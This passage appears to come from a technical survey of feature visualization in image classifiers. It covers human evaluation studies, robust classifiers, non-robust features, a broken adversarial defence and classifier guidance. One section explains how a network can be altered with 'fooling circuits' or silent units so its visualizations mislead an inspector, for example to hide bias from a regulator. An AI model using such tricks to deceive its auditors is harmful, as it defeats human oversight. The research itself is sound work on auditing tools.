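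Crowd workers were right 67% of the time with optimized references and 60% with none. Photographs, photographs blurred outside their most important patch, and a mixture of photographs and optimized images all gave 66% to 67%. Ignoring the references and always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. So optimized images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The fixed size of the squares may have hidden a small advantage, because a square often can't cover exactly the part that drives the response.

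Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again asked people to choose between two photographs, and collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than optimized images for every network they visualized, including one trained to resist adversarial changes. Newer and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. People scored about 80% with photographs as references, but much lower when the two test photographs were less extreme.

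All three experiments used the 2017 method or a version of it. In 2025 Görgün and colleagues ran a choice test of the same kind on newer methods, and their own method, VITAL, did best. The 58 participants also rated how closely pictures of inner units matched the photograph patches that excite those units most. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as MACO. But VITAL copies features from such patches, so its pictures should match them closely.

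### Networks altered to show false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's picture can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. They added a *fooling circuit* of six units to GoogLeNet. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D responds to donuts. The circuit creates a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs, but whose visualization is a donut. It relies on E, a small separate classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimization. Units B and C use E to decide which signal gets through:

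B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 12 and D = 3. Since E = 1, B is 0 and C is 12, so A is 12, the same as F. For an optimized image, E = 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The gradient of A comes only from D, the donut unit, so gradient ascent produces an image of a donut.

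The classifier can easily tell visualizations from photographs, because the search starts from noise and its images never come close to looking like photographs. It labelled 99.49% of new images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each class showed the picture of another class. This reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They also made a unit show the Mona Lisa by replacing D, the part of the circuit that determines the visualization, with a filter that stores an image. Switching off the visualization method's random shifts, rotations and resizing did not prevent the deception, because the classifier recognized the resulting images just as reliably.

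Another method needs no classifier. In a layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added the output of a *silent unit* to each existing unit's output. The silent unit's filter combines the original filter with a strong extra pattern, and its threshold is so high that photographs never activate it. Gradient ascent often pushes the original unit well beyond the highest activation that any photograph produces. Because the two filters overlap, this also pushes the silent unit over its threshold, and the extra pattern then dominates the visualization. All 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualizations after the change. The network's accuracy stayed the same, and it gave the same answers as the original network on all 5,878 photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes.

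The trick depends on a gap between the activations produced by optimized images and by photographs, which may not always exist. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 inner units of ResNet50 and found that pictures made with the 2017 method activated the units less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated them most. For a network trained to resist adversarial changes, Geirhos and colleagues had to lower the threshold, which reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

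Both tricks require someone to alter the network on purpose. A company might do so to hide a bias from a regulator who relies on feature visualization, which some researchers have proposed as an auditing tool. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it. Visualizing the original feather and donut units would also still produce their own pictures. The fooling circuit also relies on the search starting from noise. A search that started from a photograph would at first follow the feather unit, although the silent units still worked with such a start. For ordinary networks, these experiments prove only that normal behaviour on photographs does not guarantee an accurate picture.

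### Comparing activations in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether visualizations fail to match a network's behaviour when nobody has tampered with it. They compared the activations that visualizations and photographs produce in each layer of the standard GoogLeNet. They used visualizations of last-layer units because each of these units stands for a known class. If a visualization of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat, such as those that respond to paws.

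Their measure is *rank correlation*. For two images and one layer, it ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and compares the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Since typical values differ between layers, they rescaled it:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between photographs of one class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20 in some layer, the similarity would be 0.2. The similarity is 1 when visualizations are as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 when they are no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

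The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A "cat" visualization therefore had no more in common with photographs of cats over most of the network than a photograph of a pizza does. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The test covered ten random classes with ten visualizations each, because comparing everything would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

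To test whether visualizations fail only because they are unlike the training data, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class still had much more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph did. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, though visualizations may be much further from the training data than any photograph.

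Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That seems somewhat too strong. The correlation weights every activation in a layer equally, whether or not it affects the class score, so odd colours or a strange background could lower it even if the units that matter for "cat" respond normally. It also compares activations position by position, so two photographs of cats in different poses may correlate only weakly in early layers, and Geirhos and colleagues left out a few layers in which r_same and r_diff were almost equal. The low values in the middle layers are more troubling, because units there respond to parts of objects, which a good visualization should contain. A more direct test would be to switch off particular units and check whether the class scores of photographs and visualizations depend on the same ones.

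High values are also hard to interpret. Some agreement in the last layers is almost inevitable because the search maximized the class score, and different routes through the network can lead to similar activations there. A picture can also pass the check in every layer and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit does not respond to the cow.

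VITAL is a real example of this. Its basic form produces a picture of a whole mushroom for the class "agaric". When Görgün and colleagues weighted features by their estimated contribution to the class score, the picture focused on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe this as a trade-off between how easy a picture is to understand and how faithful it is to the network. The activation check would favour the whole mushroom if that picture is closer to a photograph.

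An optimized picture can also match the activations of photographs without being recognizable to people. Görgün and colleagues mapped the activations of ResNet50's second-to-last layer for photographs and visualizations of five dog breeds. Pictures from the 2017 method clustered together, away from the photographs of every breed. DeepInversion's pictures fell among photographs of the right breed, but it was hard to see a dog in them. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right groups and looked like dogs, as the method intends.

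### What a peak leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a better search can't guarantee reliable visualizations, because knowing where a function peaks does not determine its values elsewhere. In their setting, a user receives a perfect visualization, consisting of the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and the activations themselves, and has to predict the activation for some other input. Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. If the user knows only that the function is a unit in a neural network, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error.

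Two functions of a number x between 0 and 1 show why:

f₁(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, 0.5 − x)

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so both can have the same visualization. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. The user has to make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user can't tell whether the value at 0.5 is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Each function has a flat stretch where other inputs tie for lowest or highest, but adding a very slight slope would break the ties without changing the argument. Tiny neural networks can compute both functions exactly, so the counterexample doesn't require an unusual model.

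Most assumptions about the function do not help:

| What the user knows about the function | Does the visualization guarantee useful predictions? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only whether a value is nearer the top or bottom, and only if the rate is low |
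| It is linear, with several inputs | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes, exactly |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |

Feature visualization can fail even for linear functions, because pixel values have limits and the search ends in a corner of the allowed range. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer could solve this problem. If the search penalizes the squared size of the input, and the best input falls within the pixel limits, that input is proportional to the function's weights and reveals them.

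A known limit on the rate of change gives no guarantee if it is at least twice the average slope between the lowest and highest points. Training a network to resist small changes tends to make its output change more slowly, but does not by itself bring the rate of change below that threshold.

The theorem concerns the worst case. For any unit that a user predicts correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualization for which the prediction would be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such units, so the theorem does not contradict the 82% accuracy that people achieved with optimized images. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that most strongly activate a unit, since two functions can share those and differ elsewhere, yet people reached 92% with them. So the theorem can't explain why photographs work better, and the human experiments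 are a better guide to the units of real networks.

The theory suggests that units that behave more like linear functions should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. They started each search from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People tended to understand units better when the gradient turned less at the very start of the search (a correlation of −0.36), but their understanding was unrelated to how far the whole path strayed from a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

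### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still suggest using feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, which should then be confirmed by other means. Olah and colleagues had already written in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. A misleading picture does little harm if researchers test the hypothesis it leads to. For example, if a picture suggests that a unit responds to fur, they can measure the unit's activations on photographs with and without fur.

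Both groups also recommend looking at optimized images alongside photographs, which seems sensible because the two kinds of image have different weaknesses. However, in the only direct test here, Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with covered photographs, people who saw both kinds did no better than those who saw only one. Someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

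Some recent work relies on comparisons by eye or on agreement between viewers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimized images for directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" and "cat", and found them consistent with typical photographs of each concept. *SALVE* (2025) applied activation maximization, with a total variation penalty and random transformations, to the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that classify tissue images. It evaluated visualizations by observer agreement and by their closeness to real images in another network's feature space, and explicitly did not measure predictive accuracy or causal faithfulness.

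### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the failed activation check by starting the search from a photograph instead of noise. The aim is to exaggerate whatever in that photograph excites a feature. At each step, the method raises

s(T(x)) − λ·‖h(T(x)) − h(T(x₀))‖

Here x₀ is the original photograph, x is the altered one, and T applies the same random crop and added noise to both. The function h gives the activations of an early layer, so the penalty grows as the altered image's activations in that layer move away from the original's. Penalizing differences between pixels instead leads to faint patterns spread over the whole image, much like an adversarial example, while a penalty in a late layer allows distortions. An early layer keeps the changes visible and mostly confined to the relevant parts.

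These images pass the activation check because, averaged over all layers, their activations correlated more strongly with those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations did with one another. The images became more like ordinary feature visualizations when λ was set to zero, and their similarity to the class fell in the later layers when λ was very high.

Passing the check is less impressive for this method, which starts from a photograph and penalizes departures from that photograph's activations. An adversarial example made by changing a photograph very slightly would also keep nearly normal activations in the early layers. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the feature responded to the exaggerated detail in the original photograph.

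An experiment with human participants tested that more directly. It used photographs that strongly excite a feature but differ from the ones that excite it most, so ordinary dataset examples were likely to be less helpful. Participants chose which of two similar photographs would also excite the feature. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but its 2.5-point lead over dataset examples is only half the standard error of either average. Participants did best with no explanation for 17 of the 53 features.

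The method can also add features that the original photograph doesn't contain. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the score for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most, it added bus-like features to the image. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already shows a feature perfectly would hardly change, which could suggest that the feature is absent. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends displaying changes only where a separate method finds that the original image contributed to the feature's activation. That method must compare contributions across many photographs, because scaling each photograph separately could make even a trivial contribution look important.

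## Pictures made with adversarially trained classifiers

The methods described so far leave the classifier alone and restrict the image or the search. Researchers can also do the opposite, training a different classifier and then searching freely. The aim is a classifier whose answer barely moves under the tiny changes that make up speckle. The usual method is *adversarial training*, which solves

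min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and x is a training image with the correct label y. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization finds the change δ to the image, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimization finds the weights that make this worst-case loss lowest on average over the training data.

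In practice, the program takes several gradient steps on the pixels of each training image to raise the loss, and after each step it brings the total change back within the limit. It then updates the weights so that the network gives the altered image its correct label. A network trained this way is called a *robust classifier*. The limit can cap the change to each pixel value, often at 8/255 (an *L∞* limit), or cap the square root of the sum of the squared changes (an *L2* limit).

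Adversarial training removes the benefit of relying on faint patterns. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than mid-grey in pictures of dogs and 0.02 darker in pictures of cats. Thousands of such pixels together can be very informative, so ordinary training gives them weight. But changing each pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031, is enough to reverse these differences, and a network that relied on them would then give the wrong label with high confidence.

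### Gradient ascent without a regularizer

Plain gradient ascent on a robust classifier produces recognizable pictures. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used one such classifier per dataset to generate images, fill in missing parts, sharpen low-resolution images and turn one kind of object into another. They did this by maximizing class scores, without a separate image generator. To generate a picture, they started from a random sample from a normal distribution fitted to images of the class. This sample probably supplies some of the typical colours and layout, so not everything in the pictures comes from the classifier.

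Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give more direct evidence in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Using standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, they altered one photograph until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those of another. The result still looked like the first photograph with the standard network but like the second with the robust one, even when the second showed something from outside the training classes. To get a close match from the robust network, they had to change the image by far more than the ε used in training, so the benefit extends well beyond the small changes that training covers.

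They also maximized single units in that layer without a regularizer. The pictures for a unit showed the same thing whether the search began from noise or from a photograph. One unit produced insect legs and another a long fish, and the test photographs that most activated each unit showed the same features.

These searches didn't penalize noise, so the insect legs can't have come from a regularizer. But Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as itself a prior on what the network can learn. The pictures are therefore evidence about the robust network, not about a standard network trained on the same photographs. They may not be the best guide even to the robust network, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs helped people predict a robust network's responses more than optimized images did.

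Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used *randomized smoothing*, which averages a network's scores over many copies of the image with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent on the smoothed score again added recognizable features of the target class. Gradients that add such features are called *perceptually aligned*.

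The changes were large, about 0.1 per pixel value on average in an image 224 pixels square, and the pictures often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for example, contained several overlapping dishes. Smoothing with more noise tended to produce a single object instead of the scattered pieces that appeared with less noise, but it also made the classifier less accurate.

### Patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see

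If a standard classifier responds to invisible patterns, one might assume that these are accidents of training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them are real regularities in the data. They define a *feature* as any function f(x) that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is

- *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero;
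- *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero when an adversary changes each image, within the limit ε, to make y·f(x) as low as possible;
- *non-robust* if it is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose feature A averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both features separate dogs from cats equally well. If an adversary can shift either feature by 0.3, the average of y·f(x), where y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats and f(x) is the feature's value, falls to 0.7 for A and to −0.2 for B, so B is non-robust.

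To test whether real datasets contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They chose a target class for each training photograph and altered the photograph very slightly so that the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They replaced the photograph's label with the target class.
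4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs and new labels.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the training set in step 4 looks mislabelled. For example, a normal-looking dog might have the label "frog". Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

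| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is especially surprising because the fixed rule pairs everything visible in the training images with the wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like from these labels would classify every real dog as a frog. To classify real photographs correctly, the network had to learn from the invisible changes.

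This also helps explain why adversarial examples fool networks that weren't used to make them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule data. The designs that learned more from it were fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original network, as we would expect if the networks pick up the same non-robust features.

This result makes it harder to separate concepts from exploits. If the "frog" score is meant to measure whether a picture contains a frog, an altered photograph of a dog that scores high is still an exploit. But the pattern that raised the score also helps the classifier recognize real frogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor webbed feet over an invisible pattern that predicts frogs equally well. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that regularizers in feature visualization can hide features that the network uses. If they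 are right, the speckle from plain gradient ascent could be a partly accurate picture of what a standard classifier has learned.

### Objections to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) points out that visible features could have leaked into the version with random targets. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the alteration can shift it by 0.1 towards the new label. Random labels alone would make the average of label times feature zero, and the shift raises it to 0.1. This signal is weak but has the right sign, so a network that learns it can tell ordinary cats from dogs. Goh estimates that robust features can explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy.

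Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule prevents this. If the rule swaps cats and dogs, the average in the same example is −1 + 0.1, or −0.9, and a network that learns the feature learns it with the wrong sign. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%.

In another comment, Eric Wallace suggests that the new network is just copying the old one, whose mistakes carry information about how it classifies. Engstrom and colleagues agree that copying occurs but say it supports their case, because the copied features would not help on new photographs unless they were predictive. Their argument seems right, but it means the experiment shows only what one trained network can pass on to another.

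In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised the most serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. Each step of the method changes the image to make the network under attack predict the target class while ten other networks with the same design still classify the image correctly. These examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network predict the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples.

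Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on the new examples scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs and 75.9% when the test labels were shifted by the same rule, so it had learned from the visible objects, not the alterations. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples also sometimes learned more from the visible objects. This happened under an L∞ limit, where the network scored 23.7% on correct labels and 40.4% on shifted ones, but not under an L2 limit, where it scored 33.2% and 27.3%. How much a network learns from the alterations evidently depends on the details of the attack.

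Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, which a simple classifier can do even if every pixel changes by up to 0.9. A network was trained to fit 10,000 such images almost perfectly, though 10% of them had the wrong label. It then changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

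Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing bugs won't remove the ones that do. They also take Nakkiran's result as support, since the examples that did not transfer to other networks were the ones a new network learned nothing from.

The definition of a non-robust feature is less convincing than the experiment. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can invent a fragile one that agrees with it on all ordinary data. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) describes a similar case where a useful robust feature is combined with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but note that such a mixture could not produce their result, because the attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn to associate the useful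 part with the wrong label.

People can also see something in adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and were right well above chance for most of them. But choosing the most likely of several labels is much easier than seeing the object.

### Separating bugs from hidden features

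Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and gave them each photograph before and after it was altered to fool the original network. They counted the example as a bug of the original network if the copies' answers hardly changed. They concluded that the attack had altered features of the data if the answers changed as much as they do between ordinary photographs of the two classes.

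On CIFAR-10, bugs were common only when the attack was very weak. With changes of up to 1/255, 64% of successful attacks shifted the copies' answers by less than a tenth of the typical difference between the classes, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Ordinary gradient attacks of the usual size therefore rely mainly on patterns that the copies also use.

After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that Crawford and colleagues had used in training, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time, but examples built not to transfer kept it only 4% of the time and usually went back to the correct label. The random shifts and rotations used in feature visualization may therefore remove many bugs while leaving predictive hidden patterns in place.

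When separately trained networks respond to the same pattern, that pattern is therefore probably in the data, but the picture may not contain a frog. The method also assumes that networks with the same design and training data don't share bugs. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will probably fail for some designs and datasets.

### Why the gradients align

Features A and B show why robust training changes the gradient. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the best standard classifier weights each feature by its average for dogs divided by its variance. The weights are 1 for A and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for B. Gradient ascent therefore changes B ten times as fast as A, although real dogs and cats differ ten times more in A. The gradient points 79 degrees away from the line between an average cat and an average dog.

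For problems of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training has the effect of replacing each variance v with

v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c grows with the adversary's limit. If c is 0.25, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.46 and 0.31. The weights are then about 0.69 for A and 0.33 for B, and the angle shrinks to 20 degrees. Following the gradient now mostly changes the feature in which dogs and cats visibly differ.

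Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that applies to real images. They assume that photographs lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, while moving off it adds something like speckle. A classifier is *robust off the manifold* if random noise pointing off the surface changes its output much less than random noise in general does.

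They prove that, for very small noise, this is the same as having a gradient that lies almost along the surface. A small change u alters the output by approximately ∇f·u, so the average squared effect of random noise is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise points off the surface, only the part of the gradient that points off the surface contributes. When that part is nearly zero, following the gradient mostly changes the image in ways that photographs differ from one another.

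Robust training penalizes sensitivity in all directions equally, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce sensitivity more off the surface than along it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the training photographs apart, but doesn't need sensitivity off it. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

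Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable. The two were most similar at a medium level of robustness and less similar above it, so more robustness is not always better for making pictures. They concede that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this pattern, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

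This account does not fully fit that of Ilyas and colleagues. A hidden pattern that helps predict the class of ordinary photographs varies along the surface, not off it, so an ideal classifier would use it. Robust training may do both, first removing sensitivity to speckle that never occurs in photographs and then sensitivity to faint patterns that do occur in them.

### Training for aligned gradients

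Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the other direction. They trained classifiers on unaltered images and added a penalty that shrinks as the gradient for each class points closer to a target direction. Their simplest target was the direction from the current image to an arbitrary image of the class. Their best target used diffusion models to estimate the ideal gradient for the class, which by Bayes's rule is the direction that makes the image more probable given the class, minus the direction that makes it more probable in general.

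The table shows results for a small network on CIFAR-10, including accuracy under two limits on a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 limit of 0.5 | L∞ limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned with diffusion models | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
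| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for aligned gradients made these networks more robust, and stronger penalties made them more robust still. But the penalty shapes the gradient at every training image, and it may also make the classifier's output smoother. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that every classifier with meaningful gradients is robust.

The table also shows that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7 to 11 percentage points, as we would expect if it removes some useful features. *MAGIC* (2022) keeps accuracy high by training with a low limit on the adversarial changes, and the resulting "quasi-robust" classifier can still be used to make images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) instead uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model.

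Robust classifiers are also robust only to attacks of limited size. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of images correctly after attacks of up to 8/255, but only 14.2% at 16/255. A search with no limit on its changes goes much further than that, so although robust classifiers have tended to produce recognizable pictures, their training does not guarantee it.

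### Meaningful perturbations without much robustness

One defence showed how weak the link between meaningful gradients and robustness can be. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. Their classifier receives each image at several resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It makes separate predictions from several of its layers and combines them with a rule, CrossMax, that stops any single layer from dominating. Attacks on this classifier produced recognizable images of the target class. Without adversarial training, it reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

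In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the published code and suspected *gradient masking*, meaning that the gradient does not point towards the nearest adversarial examples. To check, they retrained the final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

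They then built a stronger attack. It replaced CrossMax with a simple average while searching, averaged the gradient over many random versions of each image, and took more steps. Tested against the complete defence, it produced these results on 100 images from each collection:

| Attack (L∞ limit of 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
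| Best of the stronger attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Fort discovered that an earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version.

Some of the stronger attack's changes were still easy to interpret, such as one that made a cat look like a dog, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that meaningful gradients are not trustworthy evidence of robustness. A picture shows where one search ended, and is weak evidence about exploits that a different search might find nearby. AutoAttack overestimated robustness here because of the random inputs and CrossMax. Ganz and colleagues' figures also come from AutoAttack, so they warrant some caution, although their classifiers use neither.

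### Exploits made of recognizable objects

An exploit can also be made entirely of things that people recognize. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched for small patches that make a standard ResNet-50 misclassify any image containing them. They changed the internal activations of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. They also averaged over many photographs, positions and transformations so that a patch could not depend on the details of one image.

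A patch that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that the network associated bees near colourful balls with the label "fly". They tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network was 55% confident that the original photograph showed a bee and 97% confident that the edited one showed a fly.

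The patch is an exploit because it contains no fly, but it led to a correct prediction about the network's behaviour. An optimized image can reveal a network's mistaken association even when a person recognizes everything in the image. The traffic light is convincing evidence of this because a photograph of a real object would not contain any hidden pattern that the search had put into the patch.

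Casper and colleagues present these tests as a proof of concept. They chose the objects by eye and tried up to ten natural images for most of the attacks. For each attack, they displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object had the greatest effect, so readers cannot tell from these examples how often such a guess is right.

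## Classifier guidance in diffusion models

A robust classifier can make recognizable pictures on its own, but a generator that has learned what photographs look like makes much better ones. *Classifier guidance* combines the two, using a diffusion model as the prior and a classifier's gradient to steer it towards a chosen class.

### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to photographs. At noise level t, a photograph x₀ becomes

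xₜ = √a·x₀ + √(1−a)·ε

Here ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, and a falls from 1 (the clean photograph) to 0 (pure noise) as t rises. A network sees xₜ and t and learns to predict ε. Generating an image then takes these steps:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Let the network predict the noise in the current image.
3. Remove a small part of the predicted noise and, in most versions, add a little fresh noise.
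4. Repeat at the next lower noise level, often a few hundred times.

The predicted noise divided by −√(1−a) approximates the gradient ∇log p(xₜ), the direction that makes a noisy image more probable. Researchers call this gradient the "score", but it is unrelated to the score s(x) that an optimizer raises.

### Adding a classifier with Bayes's rule

For an image x and a class y, Bayes's rule gives

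log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the image, so it has no gradient:

∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and a classifier supplies the second. Users usually multiply the second term by a *guidance scale* w to target a distribution proportional to p(x)·p(y|x)^w. This is the tilted distribution, with log p(y|x) as the score and w as the optimization pressure β.

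Suppose two images are equally probable under the prior, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 for "corgi". At w = 1, the first image gets 1.1 times the weight of the second. At w = 10, it gets 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the weight. Its advantage over an image with a probability of 0.50 grows from about 2 times to about 930 times. Raising the scale therefore removes doubtful images first and then starts to favour the most typical corgis over slightly less typical ones.

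In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), guidance changes only the mean of each denoising step. An unguided step draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Over the short distance of one step, log p(y|x) is nearly a straight line with slope g, and multiplying a normal distribution by exp(gx) moves its mean to μ + σ²g without changing its variance. With a guidance scale w, the shift is wσ²g.

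For any w other than 1, this procedure only approximates the tilted distribution, because the classifier is applied to unfinished images. Suppose one noisy image could turn into either of two equally likely pictures, with class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another can only turn into pictures with a class probability of 0.5. A perfect classifier gives both noisy images 0.5, so guidance treats them alike. But at w = 10 the tilted distribution gives the first about 180 times as much weight, because one of its possible pictures has a class probability of 0.9.

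### Quality and diversity at different scales

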